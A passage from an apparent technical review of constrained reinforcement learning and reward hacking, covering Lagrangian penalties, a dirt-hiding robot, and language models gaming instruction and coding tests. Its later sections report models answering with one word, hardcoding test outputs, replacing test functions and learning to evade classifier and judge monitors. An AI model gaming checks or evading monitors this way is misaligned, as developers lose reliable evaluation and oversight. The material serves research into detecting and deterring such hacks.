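The other two parts of the method deal with failures of constrained training. If no policy can meet a budget, the measured cost always exceeds it and the multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switching to an achievable requirement after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the policy updates were unstable. The network that predicts future rewards and costs had become very inaccurate, and performance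 collapsed.

Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1. The multiplier for requirement k becomes

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of requirements. Training raises zₖ when the agent breaks requirement k and lowers it otherwise, while a₀ sets the share left for the reward. With these normalised multipliers, the agent's training remained stable throughout the impossible phase. Normalising can't make an impossible budget achievable, but it limits the damage until the designer corrects the mistake.

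It can also leave the agent with almost no incentive to work on its task while it is still learning to meet its budgets. For example, if there are five requirements, and a₀ and four of the z values are 0 while the fifth z value has risen to 5, the fifth requirement has 97% of the total weight and the reward has less than 1%.

Roy and colleagues saw this when they imposed five requirements at once: the three above, a speed limit, and a rule that the agent stay on the ground at least 60% of the time. The agent could meet each requirement separately and still reach the goal. With all five, it met every requirement but failed at the task entirely, because training had got stuck on a trivial behaviour that the agent could hardly change without breaking a rule. This was not reward hacking, since the agent's reward was poor.

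The remedy was to make success a requirement too, with a target of reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. This gave the agent a reason to break the other rules for a while, and it eventually met all of them and reached the goal. It learned faster when the main reward could also use the success requirement's multiplier, an arrangement called a bootstrap constraint. In the example above, if the agent keeps failing and the success requirement's z also rises to 5, the reward's weight goes from less than 1% to 49%. This helps because success is rare, whereas the main reward also gives the agent a little credit for each move towards the goal.

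The same method worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. After up to 50 million training steps, the agent met four requirements and a target of reaching the goal 80% of the time.

The comparison with hand-weighted rewards isn't entirely even, because the hand-weighted agents trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million and used techniques designed for the purpose. Still, a designer would need only one such run instead of hundreds. The method removes the need to guess weights, but the designer still has to define each behaviour correctly to prevent reward hacking. For example, an agent might satisfy the marker requirement by keeping the marker at the edge of its view, which a player might not recognise as looking at it.

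### Oscillation, early violations and tuning

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods, which use multipliers to enforce budgets, dominate safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use a learned model of the environment. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but must still choose the multiplier's starting value and how fast it changes. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that agents may earn little reward if either setting is high and may break the constraints if it is lower.

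Achiam and colleagues found that starting the penalty multiplier at 0 allowed violations during training, while starting it at 1,000 kept a simple point robot within its limit but greatly reduced its reward. They argue that even a high starting value may not keep the agent safe for long, because once the multiplier has fallen, the agent can learn a new skill that requires a larger penalty again.

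Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often agents break the limit during training. They used four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite much like Safety Gym, with the same budget of 25. They compared the ordinary multiplier update with the PID update that Stooke and colleagues designed to reduce oscillation. The table shows the best reward each method achieved within budget and the share of time it spent over budget after first reaching it.

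| Task | Best reward, ordinary | Time over budget, ordinary | Best reward, PID | Time over budget, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the budget | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

With the ordinary update, agents that had come within budget went back over it for between a fifth and almost half of the remaining time. PID control made the multiplier steadier on all four tasks but reduced violations on only two. On the Goal task, the agent never got within budget.

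Spoor and colleagues' test of PID control was limited. They tried only one group of settings, with the derivative term switched off, and did not use the correction for reward scale that Stooke and colleagues recommend. Their results are better evidence that PID control needs tuning for each task than that it doesn't work.

Violations during training may not matter much in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. A designer could save many versions of the agent and deploy the best one that stayed within the limit on violations. That seems reasonable as long as the designer tests the chosen version again on new episodes, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. This approach doesn't protect a robot that has to learn in the real world, where violations during training can cause harm.

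A method can also lower the average cost while making the worst episodes worse. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues recorded costs while a simulated car learned to reach goals. PID control had a lower average cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the Lagrangian method. Their own method adds the remaining cost budget to the state. It had an average cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes, with similar performance on the task. *Sauté RL* also reports that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on another task, Reacher.

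Researchers are still trying to reduce oscillation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute it to sensitivity to settings and to the delay between a change in cost and the multiplier's response. They borrow another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Ordinary and PID updates are special cases of their method. The largest reductions they found were 74% in the number of violations and 89% in their size.

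Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid training a separate multiplier. They argue that the policy and the multiplier respond to each other, so a bad step in either can disrupt all of training. At each update, their method looks for the smallest policy change that improves every goal by a set amount and keeps every estimated cost within its limit. If the agent is already over a limit, the update ignores the goals and only reduces costs. Their agents met the constraints on every task tested.

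Kim and colleagues also criticise ordinary weighted sums. When goals conflict, an update to the neural network that improves the total can worsen performance on one of them, and training can get stuck. They found that two-legged and humanoid robots were especially prone to this and could end up falling over repeatedly.

### When a tuned fixed penalty works as well

Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with a wide range of fixed penalties to find the best one for each task, trying 25 weights on the Goal task alone. The best weight differed from task to task with no obvious pattern, and reward fell when the weight was too high. The trade-off between reward and cost was almost a straight line, which may help explain why the results were so sensitive to the weight. With a trade-off like that, a small change in the weight can change the best policy a lot, as in the example of the risk worth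 taking 30% of the time.

On the Circle and Goal tasks, the best fixed penalty and the ordinary adaptive multiplier ended with about the same reward and cost. On the Button and Push tasks, the adaptive multiplier led to higher reward, although training on Push had not fully levelled off.

In theory, a fixed penalty with the right weight should have the same best score as the constrained problem. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Their adaptive multiplier started at 0.001, so agents first learned to earn reward and only later had to cut their costs. A fixed penalty applies in full from the start, when an unskilled agent has little reward to offset it, so the agent learns more cautiously. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* similarly argues that a penalty large enough to restrain a skilled agent may lead a beginner to avoid the cost and ignore the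 reward.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the usable range of penalty multipliers varies between tasks. It reports the largest fixed multiplier tested at which trained agents kept more than 75% of their no-penalty reward. This was 1 in DarkRoom, a simple grid task; 10 for the HalfCheetah robot and a car that had to reach goals; and 30 for the Ant robot and a point robot that had to reach goals. An adaptive multiplier peaked on average at between 25% and 46% of that maximum, then slowly declined. It peaked within the first three episodes on every task except DarkRoom.

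A fixed penalty is therefore most practical when the designer can try many weights and expects the task and the scale of the reward to stay the same. A full set of results from that search also shows which weight to use if the budget changes.

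## Does a constraint aimed at a known hack remove it?

A constraint can remove a hack that its cost signal detects, but it doesn't ensure that the agent then does the intended task, and it has no effect on hacks the signal misses. The simulated robots in the previous section had accurate cost signals and no faulty sensor to exploit. In the tests below, agents can raise their scores without doing what the designer wants, so the results depend on how many of these hacks the cost signal detects.

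### A robot that can hide dirt

Osei built a small simulated world with a deliberate gap between the proxy reward and the true objective. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a bin. An episode lasts 40 steps. At each step the robot can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, at the bin, empties the load. The robot can carry only one load at a time.

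The proxy score is the number of cells that a sensor registers as clean, including cells where a rug covers the dirt. It starts at 20 and can reach at most 24, since the bin's cell doesn't count. The true score is the number of loads that the robot puts in the bin. The cost signal adds 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying a load when the episode ends.

Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and found that the sensor's readings barely distinguished them. One policy covered all the dirt, which gave it the maximum proxy score of 24 and a true score of 0. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 on the proxy, with a true score of 3.6.

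Osei then trained one robot on changes in the proxy score alone, and another on the same reward minus 2 points per unit of cost. Neither robot's reward included the true score. Both received a small bonus for approaching the next piece of dirt, or the bin when loaded. This bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

| Measure | Proxy reward only | Proxy reward with cost penalty |
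|---|---|---|
| Final proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| True score, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |

The penalised robot stopped hiding dirt and put half of it in the bin, while its proxy score was the same as the cheating robot's.

### Why the proxy equals the true score plus the cost

The cost signal fits this world unusually well. At the end of an episode, each piece of dirt has met one of four fates.

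| Fate of the dirt | Gain in proxy | True score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Put in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up and still on board at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never touched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains a proxy point as soon as it picks up dirt, because the cell is then empty. It earns the true point only on reaching the bin. In every row, the gain in the proxy equals the true score plus the cost, so the same holds for all four pieces together:

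proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" means the gain over the episode, not the final count of clean cells. Osei proves the identity from the first three cases, and the fourth adds only zeros.

For the penalised robot, the identity gives 3 = 2 + 1. Since this robot covered nothing, the cost of 1 must come from a load it was still carrying when time ran out. Osei says the robot abandoned no dirt, but these figures show that it abandoned one load.

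Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2 for the cheating robot, but its final proxy score of 23 is three above the starting score, so this sum leaves out one cleared cell. If the robot picked up the piece from that cell and never delivered it, the correct sum is 3 = 0 + 3 and the identity still holds.

### What a hard cap would guarantee

Suppose something keeps the cost at or below a fixed number K in every episode. Because the true score equals the proxy gain minus the cost,

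true ≥ proxy − K

With K = 1, a robot that clears three cells must have put at least two loads in the bin. With K = 0, it must have put a load in the bin for every cell it cleared. This bound holds in every episode, whereas an average budget would guarantee it only on average.

Osei suggests enforcing the cap by masking actions or ending the episode once the robot has used up its allowance. Masking works well against hiding. If the designer removes the cover action altogether, the only remaining cost is an abandoned load. The robot can carry only one load, so the cost can't exceed 1, however badly the robot has learned.

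Getting from K = 1 to K = 0 is harder. The cost of an abandoned load arises at the last step, when it is too late to block the action that caused it. A safeguard would have to stop the robot from picking up dirt it can't deliver in time, and make sure it takes any dirt it does pick up to the bin. Ending the episode early would make matters worse, because a robot that stops while carrying a load has abandoned it.

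### What the experiment tested

As the opening section mentioned, Osei trained the "constrained" robot on a weighted sum and never ran the hard cap. The identity shows what different penalties do in this world. Leaving aside discounting and the bonus for approaching targets, the total training reward is

proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

At λ = 1, the last term disappears. The training reward then equals the true score, even though the training algorithm never measures that score. When λ is below 1, each hidden piece of dirt still earns some reward. For example, suppose the robot has time to put only three of the four pieces in the bin.

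| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin three, leave one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bin three, hide one | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hide all four | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

A penalty of 0.5 makes the robot prefer the bin to the rug when it has time for both, but it still gains half a point by hiding the last piece. At 1 it gains nothing from hiding dirt, and at 2 it loses a point for each piece it hides. Few designers could work out the right penalty this easily, which is possible here because one unit of cost always corresponds to exactly one undeserved point.

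Osei used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its value. This doesn't affect hiding, because the robot gains the proxy point and receives the penalty in the same step. But it gains a point as soon as it picks up dirt and is penalised for abandoning it only at step 40. If the robot picks up a load at step 20, the discounted penalty is only 0.72 instead of 2, less than the point it gains. The robot's inputs also contain no clock, so it can't detect when the episode is about to end. The penalty therefore deters abandonment less than hiding, which may help explain the load left on board. Osei attributes the unfinished cleaning to poor navigation, with the robot moving back and forth near the edge of the grid.

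The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes and the unpenalised one for 500. Half of the data in each of the penalised robot's updates came from 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning. These demonstrations seem to have been essential. In an earlier version, the robot's new experience gradually overwrote them in memory, and its true score fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty.

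Hiding dirt takes one action, which a robot soon tries by chance. Actually cleaning requires it to find dirt, pick it up, travel to the bin and empty the load. A penalty can make hiding unprofitable without helping the robot discover this sequence. Osei didn't report a robot with demonstrations but no penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty and the demonstrations each contributed. Both trained robots used a single layout, and Osei leaves open whether the fix would work on others.

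### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot that does nothing satisfies the guarantee. Its proxy gain, true score and cost are all 0, so it meets any cap. The inequality limits how far the true score can fall below the proxy gain, but it doesn't require either to be high.

The designer can fix this by adding a minimum proxy gain. If the robot must clear at least three cells and its cost must not exceed 1, the identity guarantees at least two loads in the bin. Roy and colleagues did something similar when they required success from game characters that had been idle. The minimum is useful here only because the cap on cost limits how much proxy gain the robot can get by cheating.

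A hack that the designer hasn't listed does more damage. For illustration, imagine that the robot could also smear the sensor's lens so that a dirty cell registers as clean. This would add 1 to the proxy and nothing to the true score or the cost. If u is the number of points gained through such tricks, the identity becomes

proxy = true + cost + u

A robot that used this trick for all four dirty cells would have a proxy gain of 4, a cost of 0 and a true score of 0. Under a cap of K = 0, the original guarantee would have implied a true score of 4. Raising the penalty wouldn't help either, because the trick has no recorded cost and so earns a full point at any λ.

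Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on the structure of this world, where each piece of dirt has one clear fate and the robot carries one load at a time. The paper compares the sensor to automated screens for AI-designed biological sequences, which an unsafe sequence can pass. Listing every way an unsafe sequence could pass would be far harder than listing the fates of four pieces of dirt.

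### Penalising any lasting change

A designer can penalise side effects in general instead of listing hacks. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) derives a penalty from the state of the environment, so nobody has to specify it for each task. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent loses a point when it opens a door and regains the point when it closes the door, so only changes that the agent leaves in place affect the final total.

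Their agents also ranked objectives instead of adding them up. In the basic version, described in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent maximises one reward, then uses a second only to choose among the policies that are best on the first. If the warehouse robot ranked avoiding collisions first, it would always drive slowly, because slow driving causes the fewest collisions. In a thresholded version, improvements on the first objective stop counting once it is good enough. With a threshold of 3 collisions, slow and medium driving are equally acceptable, so the robot chooses medium for its extra deliveries, as it would under a budget of 3.

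The 2021 experiments compared low-impact agents with an agent that pursued only its main task. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, ran agents in the same four gridworlds and included an equally weighted sum. In both studies, a separate performance score that the agents never received measured what the designer wanted.

- **Doors.** The agent can go through two doors or take a longer corridor. Leaving a door open costs 10 performance points.
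- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes longer. Each wall that the box ends up touching costs 25 performance points.
- **Breakable bottles.** The agent must deliver two bottles and may drop one if it carries both at once. A dropped bottle breaks and costs 50 performance points.
- **Unbreakable bottles.** The task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.

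The table gives average performance after 5,000 training episodes. For the last column, Smith and colleagues multiplied the cost signal by 100 before adding it to the main reward.

| World | Sum, equal weights | Thresholded agent | Sum, cost × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.62 |

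With equal weights, the weighted sum did much worse than the thresholded agent in the three worlds where shortcuts caused lasting damage. It matched that agent almost exactly when the cost was weighted more heavily.

In the door task, for example, leaving both doors open earns 45 points on the main task and loses 1 point for side effects, for a total of 44. Closing them takes two more steps and earns 43. The agent should therefore leave them open if the weights are equal, and close them if the weight on side effects is above 2. In the tests, multiplying the side-effect penalty by 10 worked in the door task but not in Sokoban.

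The threshold still had a practical advantage. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the main reward by 100, the thresholded agent's results hardly changed, while the weighted sum's score with breakable bottles fell to 16.25. But when they shrank the cost signal to a tenth of its original size, the thresholded agent also left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner, because its threshold was set for the original units and now allowed more damage.

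Thresholds can also make learning difficult. An agent may stop doing anything useful during training if it finds that every action that could finish the task also risks exceeding the threshold. With breakable bottles, the thresholded agent's progress on its main task stalled in some runs around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. Small errors in the agent's estimates can matter too, because they can change whether an action near the threshold counts as acceptable. The 2021 paper identified this problem, and *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* later found that noisy estimates critically affected whether such agents learned stably. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods of this kind sometimes failed to reach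 the goal at all.

Smith and colleagues therefore tried a smooth alternative that magnifies losses and shrinks gains before adding them up. A gain of 3 counts for about 1.4 and a loss of 3 for about −19. The agent using this method learned faster than the thresholded agent in three of the four worlds and performed about as well by the end. In Sokoban, however, it averaged 4.36 points, compared with 40 for the thresholded agent.

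If an agent judges each action by its worst effect on any objective, then with enough objectives every action may look worse than doing nothing, as Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the agent could ask a person for guidance when this happens.

A general cost signal can also create new hacks. For example, if the signal in the doors world also registered doors that people open, the agent could protect its score by keeping people away from the doors.

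### Requirements met with empty answers

Language models can satisfy a list of requirements with very little work. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions using two different rewards. The first came from IFTrain, an existing dataset that adds requirements, such as using no word more than four times, to ordinary requests. A program checks the requirements, and the reward is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not the answer deals with the request.

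Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on this reward and tested it regularly on 200 held-out requests. By step 180, its reward had levelled off at the maximum of 1. By then, the median length of its answers had fallen from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18.

Many of these short answers were useless, though a short answer can be a good one. One request was for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered with the single word "China" and received full marks. Another was for the number of solutions to an equation, with quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The model produced a long string of quotation marks and ascending numbers, which also received full marks. At step 180, 28.5% of answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least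 0.8. By step 390, the share had risen to 38%.

The second reward came from LIFT-Train, which Goldstein and colleagues created. Each task is to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. A program checks requirements about form, such as writing a section in German, and another language model judges requirements about what a section must discuss. With this reward, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words.

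The table shows the model's scores on four tests of instruction following, before training and after 180 steps on each reward.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, resembles IFTrain | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench, resembles LIFT-Train | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each reward mainly improved the test that resembled it. On the other two tests, the model became slightly worse with IFTrain and slightly better with LIFT-Train. The collapse in answer length is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than these small differences.

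The two datasets also differ in topics and format, which might have affected the results. To check, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's. The answers didn't collapse in length with this version either. The topics still differed, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it supports their view that checking content made the difference.

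A stricter way of combining the requirements would not have solved IFTrain's problem. Its reward already gave almost nothing to an answer that broke a single rule, so the model couldn't make up for breaking one rule by following the others. LIFT-Train uses a more forgiving weighted sum, with 10% of the score for following the outline and 90% for all the other requirements. It led to better behaviour because its reward included checks on what the designers wanted.

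Goldstein and colleagues say that a LIFT-Train answer scores close to zero if it meets every formatting requirement but isn't a meaningful document. Their formula doesn't support this in general, because the requirements that make up 90% of the reward cover language, capital letters and word counts as well as content. If half of those requirements concern form, an answer could earn 0.45 points by meeting them and another 0.1 by following the outline. The reward works because the other 0.45 points require relevant content, so an answer without it scores far below the maximum.

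The judge also makes mistakes. People labelled 305 of its cases and decided that 78 answers failed the requirement being checked, but the judge passed 45 of these. Goldstein and colleagues didn't choose the cases purely at random, so the judge's error rate in training may be different. When the judge read the whole document instead of the relevant section, it passed 68 of the 78. The model didn't learn to exploit these errors in 390 steps, but the same model trained for longer, or a more capable one, might.

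### When to trust a cost signal

A designer can trust a cost signal to the extent that it accounts for every way the proxy can rise without real progress. The cleaning world is small enough to check this by listing every fate of the dirt. Elsewhere, the designer can measure the true objective in a sample of episodes and calculate

proxy − true − cost

with all three in the same units. If the warehouse robot scans 100 parcels as delivered, a person finds 30 on the right shelf, and the cost signal records 60 false scans, then 10 scans remain unexplained. They may come from a hack that nobody has listed, and no limit on recorded false scans will stop it.

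A result of zero is reassuring only about the policy that was tested. Further training may teach the agent a trick that the earlier policy never used, so the designer has to repeat the check on the new policy. The designer should also keep the sample out of the training reward, because an agent trained on the audit may learn to pass it without improving its work.

Before training, the designer can test whether a system could satisfy the constraints without doing the task, by scoring an idle robot or a one-word answer. If either meets every constraint and gets close to the maximum reward, the reward needs a measure of useful work before any constraint can help.

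## How large must a penalty be to stop a language model gaming its tests?

A penalty deters cheating if it makes cheating earn less on average than honest work, counting the cheats that go unnoticed. A small penalty is enough on easy tasks, because honest work already earns most of the reward, but hard tasks need a much larger one. Large penalties cause problems if the monitor (a classifier or model that flags suspected hacks during training) also flags honest work.

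### The deterrence condition

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. It can try to solve the problem, which works with probability p, or game the tests, which always works. The monitor catches a cheat with probability q and the penalty is λ points. Cheating then earns 1 − qλ on average and honest work earns p, so honest work pays more when

λ > (1 − p) / q

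The table shows the penalty that λ must exceed.

| Task | Chance of honest success | Monitor catches 90% | Monitor catches 50% | Monitor catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.22 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Hard | 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |

Developers often set one penalty for a whole training set. If the penalty is 1 point and the monitor catches half of all cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.5 on every task. The model should then learn to work honestly on the easy task, where honest work earns 0.8, and to cheat on the hard one, where it earns 0.1.

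*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from the same condition, which the economist Gary Becker applied to law enforcement in 1968. Becker's model implies that inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. Nobody can pay a fine greater than their wealth, but the developer of an AI agent can write a penalty of any size into the training objective. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same economics to systems in which one model solves a task and another decides whether the answer is worth checking. In such a system, q depends partly on the checker's incentives, so it is not a fixed number.

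### How false alarms limit the penalty

Suppose the monitor also flags honest attempts, with probability f. Honest work then earns p − fλ, and the penalty has to exceed (1 − p)/(q − f). It must also stay below p/f, or honest work earns less than nothing and the model does better by submitting an empty answer, assuming the monitor ignores empty answers. Some penalty meets both conditions only if

f < pq

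With a monitor that catches 90% of cheats, a penalty can work on the hard task only if the false alarm rate is below 9%. At a 5% false alarm rate, any penalty between about 1.06 and 2 works on the hard task, and any between about 0.24 and 16 works on the easy task.

Checking only one attempt in a hundred doesn't change this condition, because it lowers q and f by the same factor. The developer can compensate for rare checks by making the penalty a hundred times larger, as Becker's model suggests, but if the monitor raises too many false alarms, no penalty of any size will work.

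### Four penalty weights on one coding model

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty while training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. The model had up to three tries at each problem and saw feedback from visible tests. It couldn't edit the tests, but it could write a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers.

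The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and ψ is the monitor's score, from 0 to 1. The monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states as the model writes code. After up to 120 training steps, the model wrote programs for 60 problems it hadn't trained on, and a separate language model judged which of the passing programs were cheats. In some runs, part of the training set had tests with a wrong expected answer, which a program could pass only by cheating.

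| Weight λ | Tests in the training set | Cheats, share of passing programs | Honest passes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some wrong | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | Some wrong | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | Some wrong | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | Some wrong | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| 0 | All correct | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | All correct | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 10 | All correct | 4.7% | 28.7% |

In a third setting, where training let the model drift further from its starting point, the gaming rate was 91% without a penalty and 2.8% with a weight of 10. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for some of these settings, such as 4.0% instead of 2.4% at a weight of 2, but the pattern is the same. Strong penalties also led to more working programs. The share of attempts that were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests was 16–17%, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

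The monitor's scores help explain why a weight of 0.5 failed. It gave cheats an average score of 0.88, so a cheat still earned 0.56 points, while an honest failure averaged −0.08, so cheating was the best option when the tests were wrong. At a weight of 1, a cheat still earned about 0.11 points, slightly more than an honest failure. At a weight of 2, the same monitor score would reduce a cheat's reward to about −0.8.

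Longer training changed the results for the two weaker penalties. Cheating fell to zero over steps 260–360 at a weight of 1, but rose to 94.8% over steps 140–240 at a weight of 0.5. Only five or six runs went this far, but they show that 120 steps can be too few to judge a penalty close to the threshold.

The heaviest weight, 10, caused a different failure with another monitor, which reads the model's internal states as it replies to a question about whether it answered truthfully. Late in the first 120 steps, this monitor's false alarms took an average of 1.99 points from honest passing programs, about twice what they earned for passing. In ten runs that continued to step 360, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%, and by then 90% of attempts contained no program. With Jiang and colleagues' own monitor, the average penalty on honest programs was 0.05 points, and honest passes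 fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. A version of the truthfulness monitor trained on more complete labels didn't lead to this collapse either.

A large penalty can also obscure the difference between success and failure. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO, which divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one passes honestly, six fail, and one cheats and gets a monitor score of 1. The honest pass ends up 2 standard deviations above the failures at a penalty weight of 2, but only about 0.33 above them at a weight of 10, because the cheat's score of −9 increases the standard deviation. While cheats are still common, the model therefore learns mostly to avoid cheating and very little about solving the problem.

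The prompt invited shortcuts by telling the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and stating that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Before reinforcement learning, the model took shortcuts in 22% of attempts with this prompt and in 0.9% with a neutral one. The cheating rates without a penalty are therefore a poor guide to how often a coding model would cheat under ordinary instructions. The experiment is more useful for testing how large a penalty must be when both the reward and the prompt encourage cheating.

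Models can also learn to evade a monitor. When Jiang and colleagues used a simple text classifier as the monitor, again at a weight of 10, cheats returned later in training, reaching 46% of passing programs. The classifier scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. The monitor that reads internal states, which was not used in this training, flagged 96% of the 344 shortcuts. Even at a weight of 10, a cheat that scores below 0.1 earns more than a failed program that isn't flagged.

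### Ten runs for each kind of penalty

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems, giving it 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled. They did not invite the model to cheat, but the prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace that function with its own. An earlier version of the experiment, *Steering RL Training* (2025), found that the model started doing this within about 80 to 100 training steps.

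Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times. They counted a run as hacked if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

They then worked out what a penalty of 3 points should do if the monitor is right 90% of the time and the model solves 35% of problems, roughly its rate when hacking usually began:

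cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn slightly more reward than gaming the tests. At a 20% solve rate, where the model starts on these problems, both earn 0.8. The table extends the calculation to the study's other monitors, using a 35% solve rate and the error rates Wong and colleagues measured before training. The simulated monitors are given the right answer but sometimes report the wrong one at random.

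| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest work flagged | Cheating earns | Honest work earns | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Language model as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| Probe of internal states | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 4.7 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.9 |

By these figures, a penalty of 3 was slightly too small for the judge and far too small for the probe, and most runs with either monitor were hacked. But the calculation doesn't explain why the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, when it should have left cheating far more rewarding than the judge did. The simulated monitor's mistakes were random, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them as it could the real monitors' mistakes. In three runs with the judge, the judge's accuracy fell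 by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges on the same answers fell by 30–34%.

The judges' error rates before training do not reliably predict the penalty needed later. Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy before training, but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the more capable one and 12.7% after training with the other.

Wong and colleagues also tried penalties of 1.5 and 6 points, and three ways of acting on the monitor's output. A thresholded penalty is the same for every flagged answer, while a graded penalty rises with the monitor's score, so nearly every answer loses something. The third method drops flagged answers from training. Light penalties didn't reduce hacking at all, because even without escaping the monitor, the model still gained reward by hacking despite the occasional penalty. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often but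 put more pressure on the model to escape the probe.

Under the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the model stopped solving problems and returned worthless answers, such as a short program that made no attempt at the task. Such a program still earns 0.5 points for compiling. An honest attempt earns another 1.05 points on average at a 35% solve rate, but a 6-point graded penalty cancels that gain if the monitor gives honest work an average score of 0.175. Across the whole study, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed, all in the coding task.

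### Easier tasks and better monitors

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with easier training problems. When the model could solve 49% of problems at the start instead of 20%, it hacked in six of ten unmonitored runs instead of all ten. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026) similarly observes that models hack when using the loophole is easier than doing the task.

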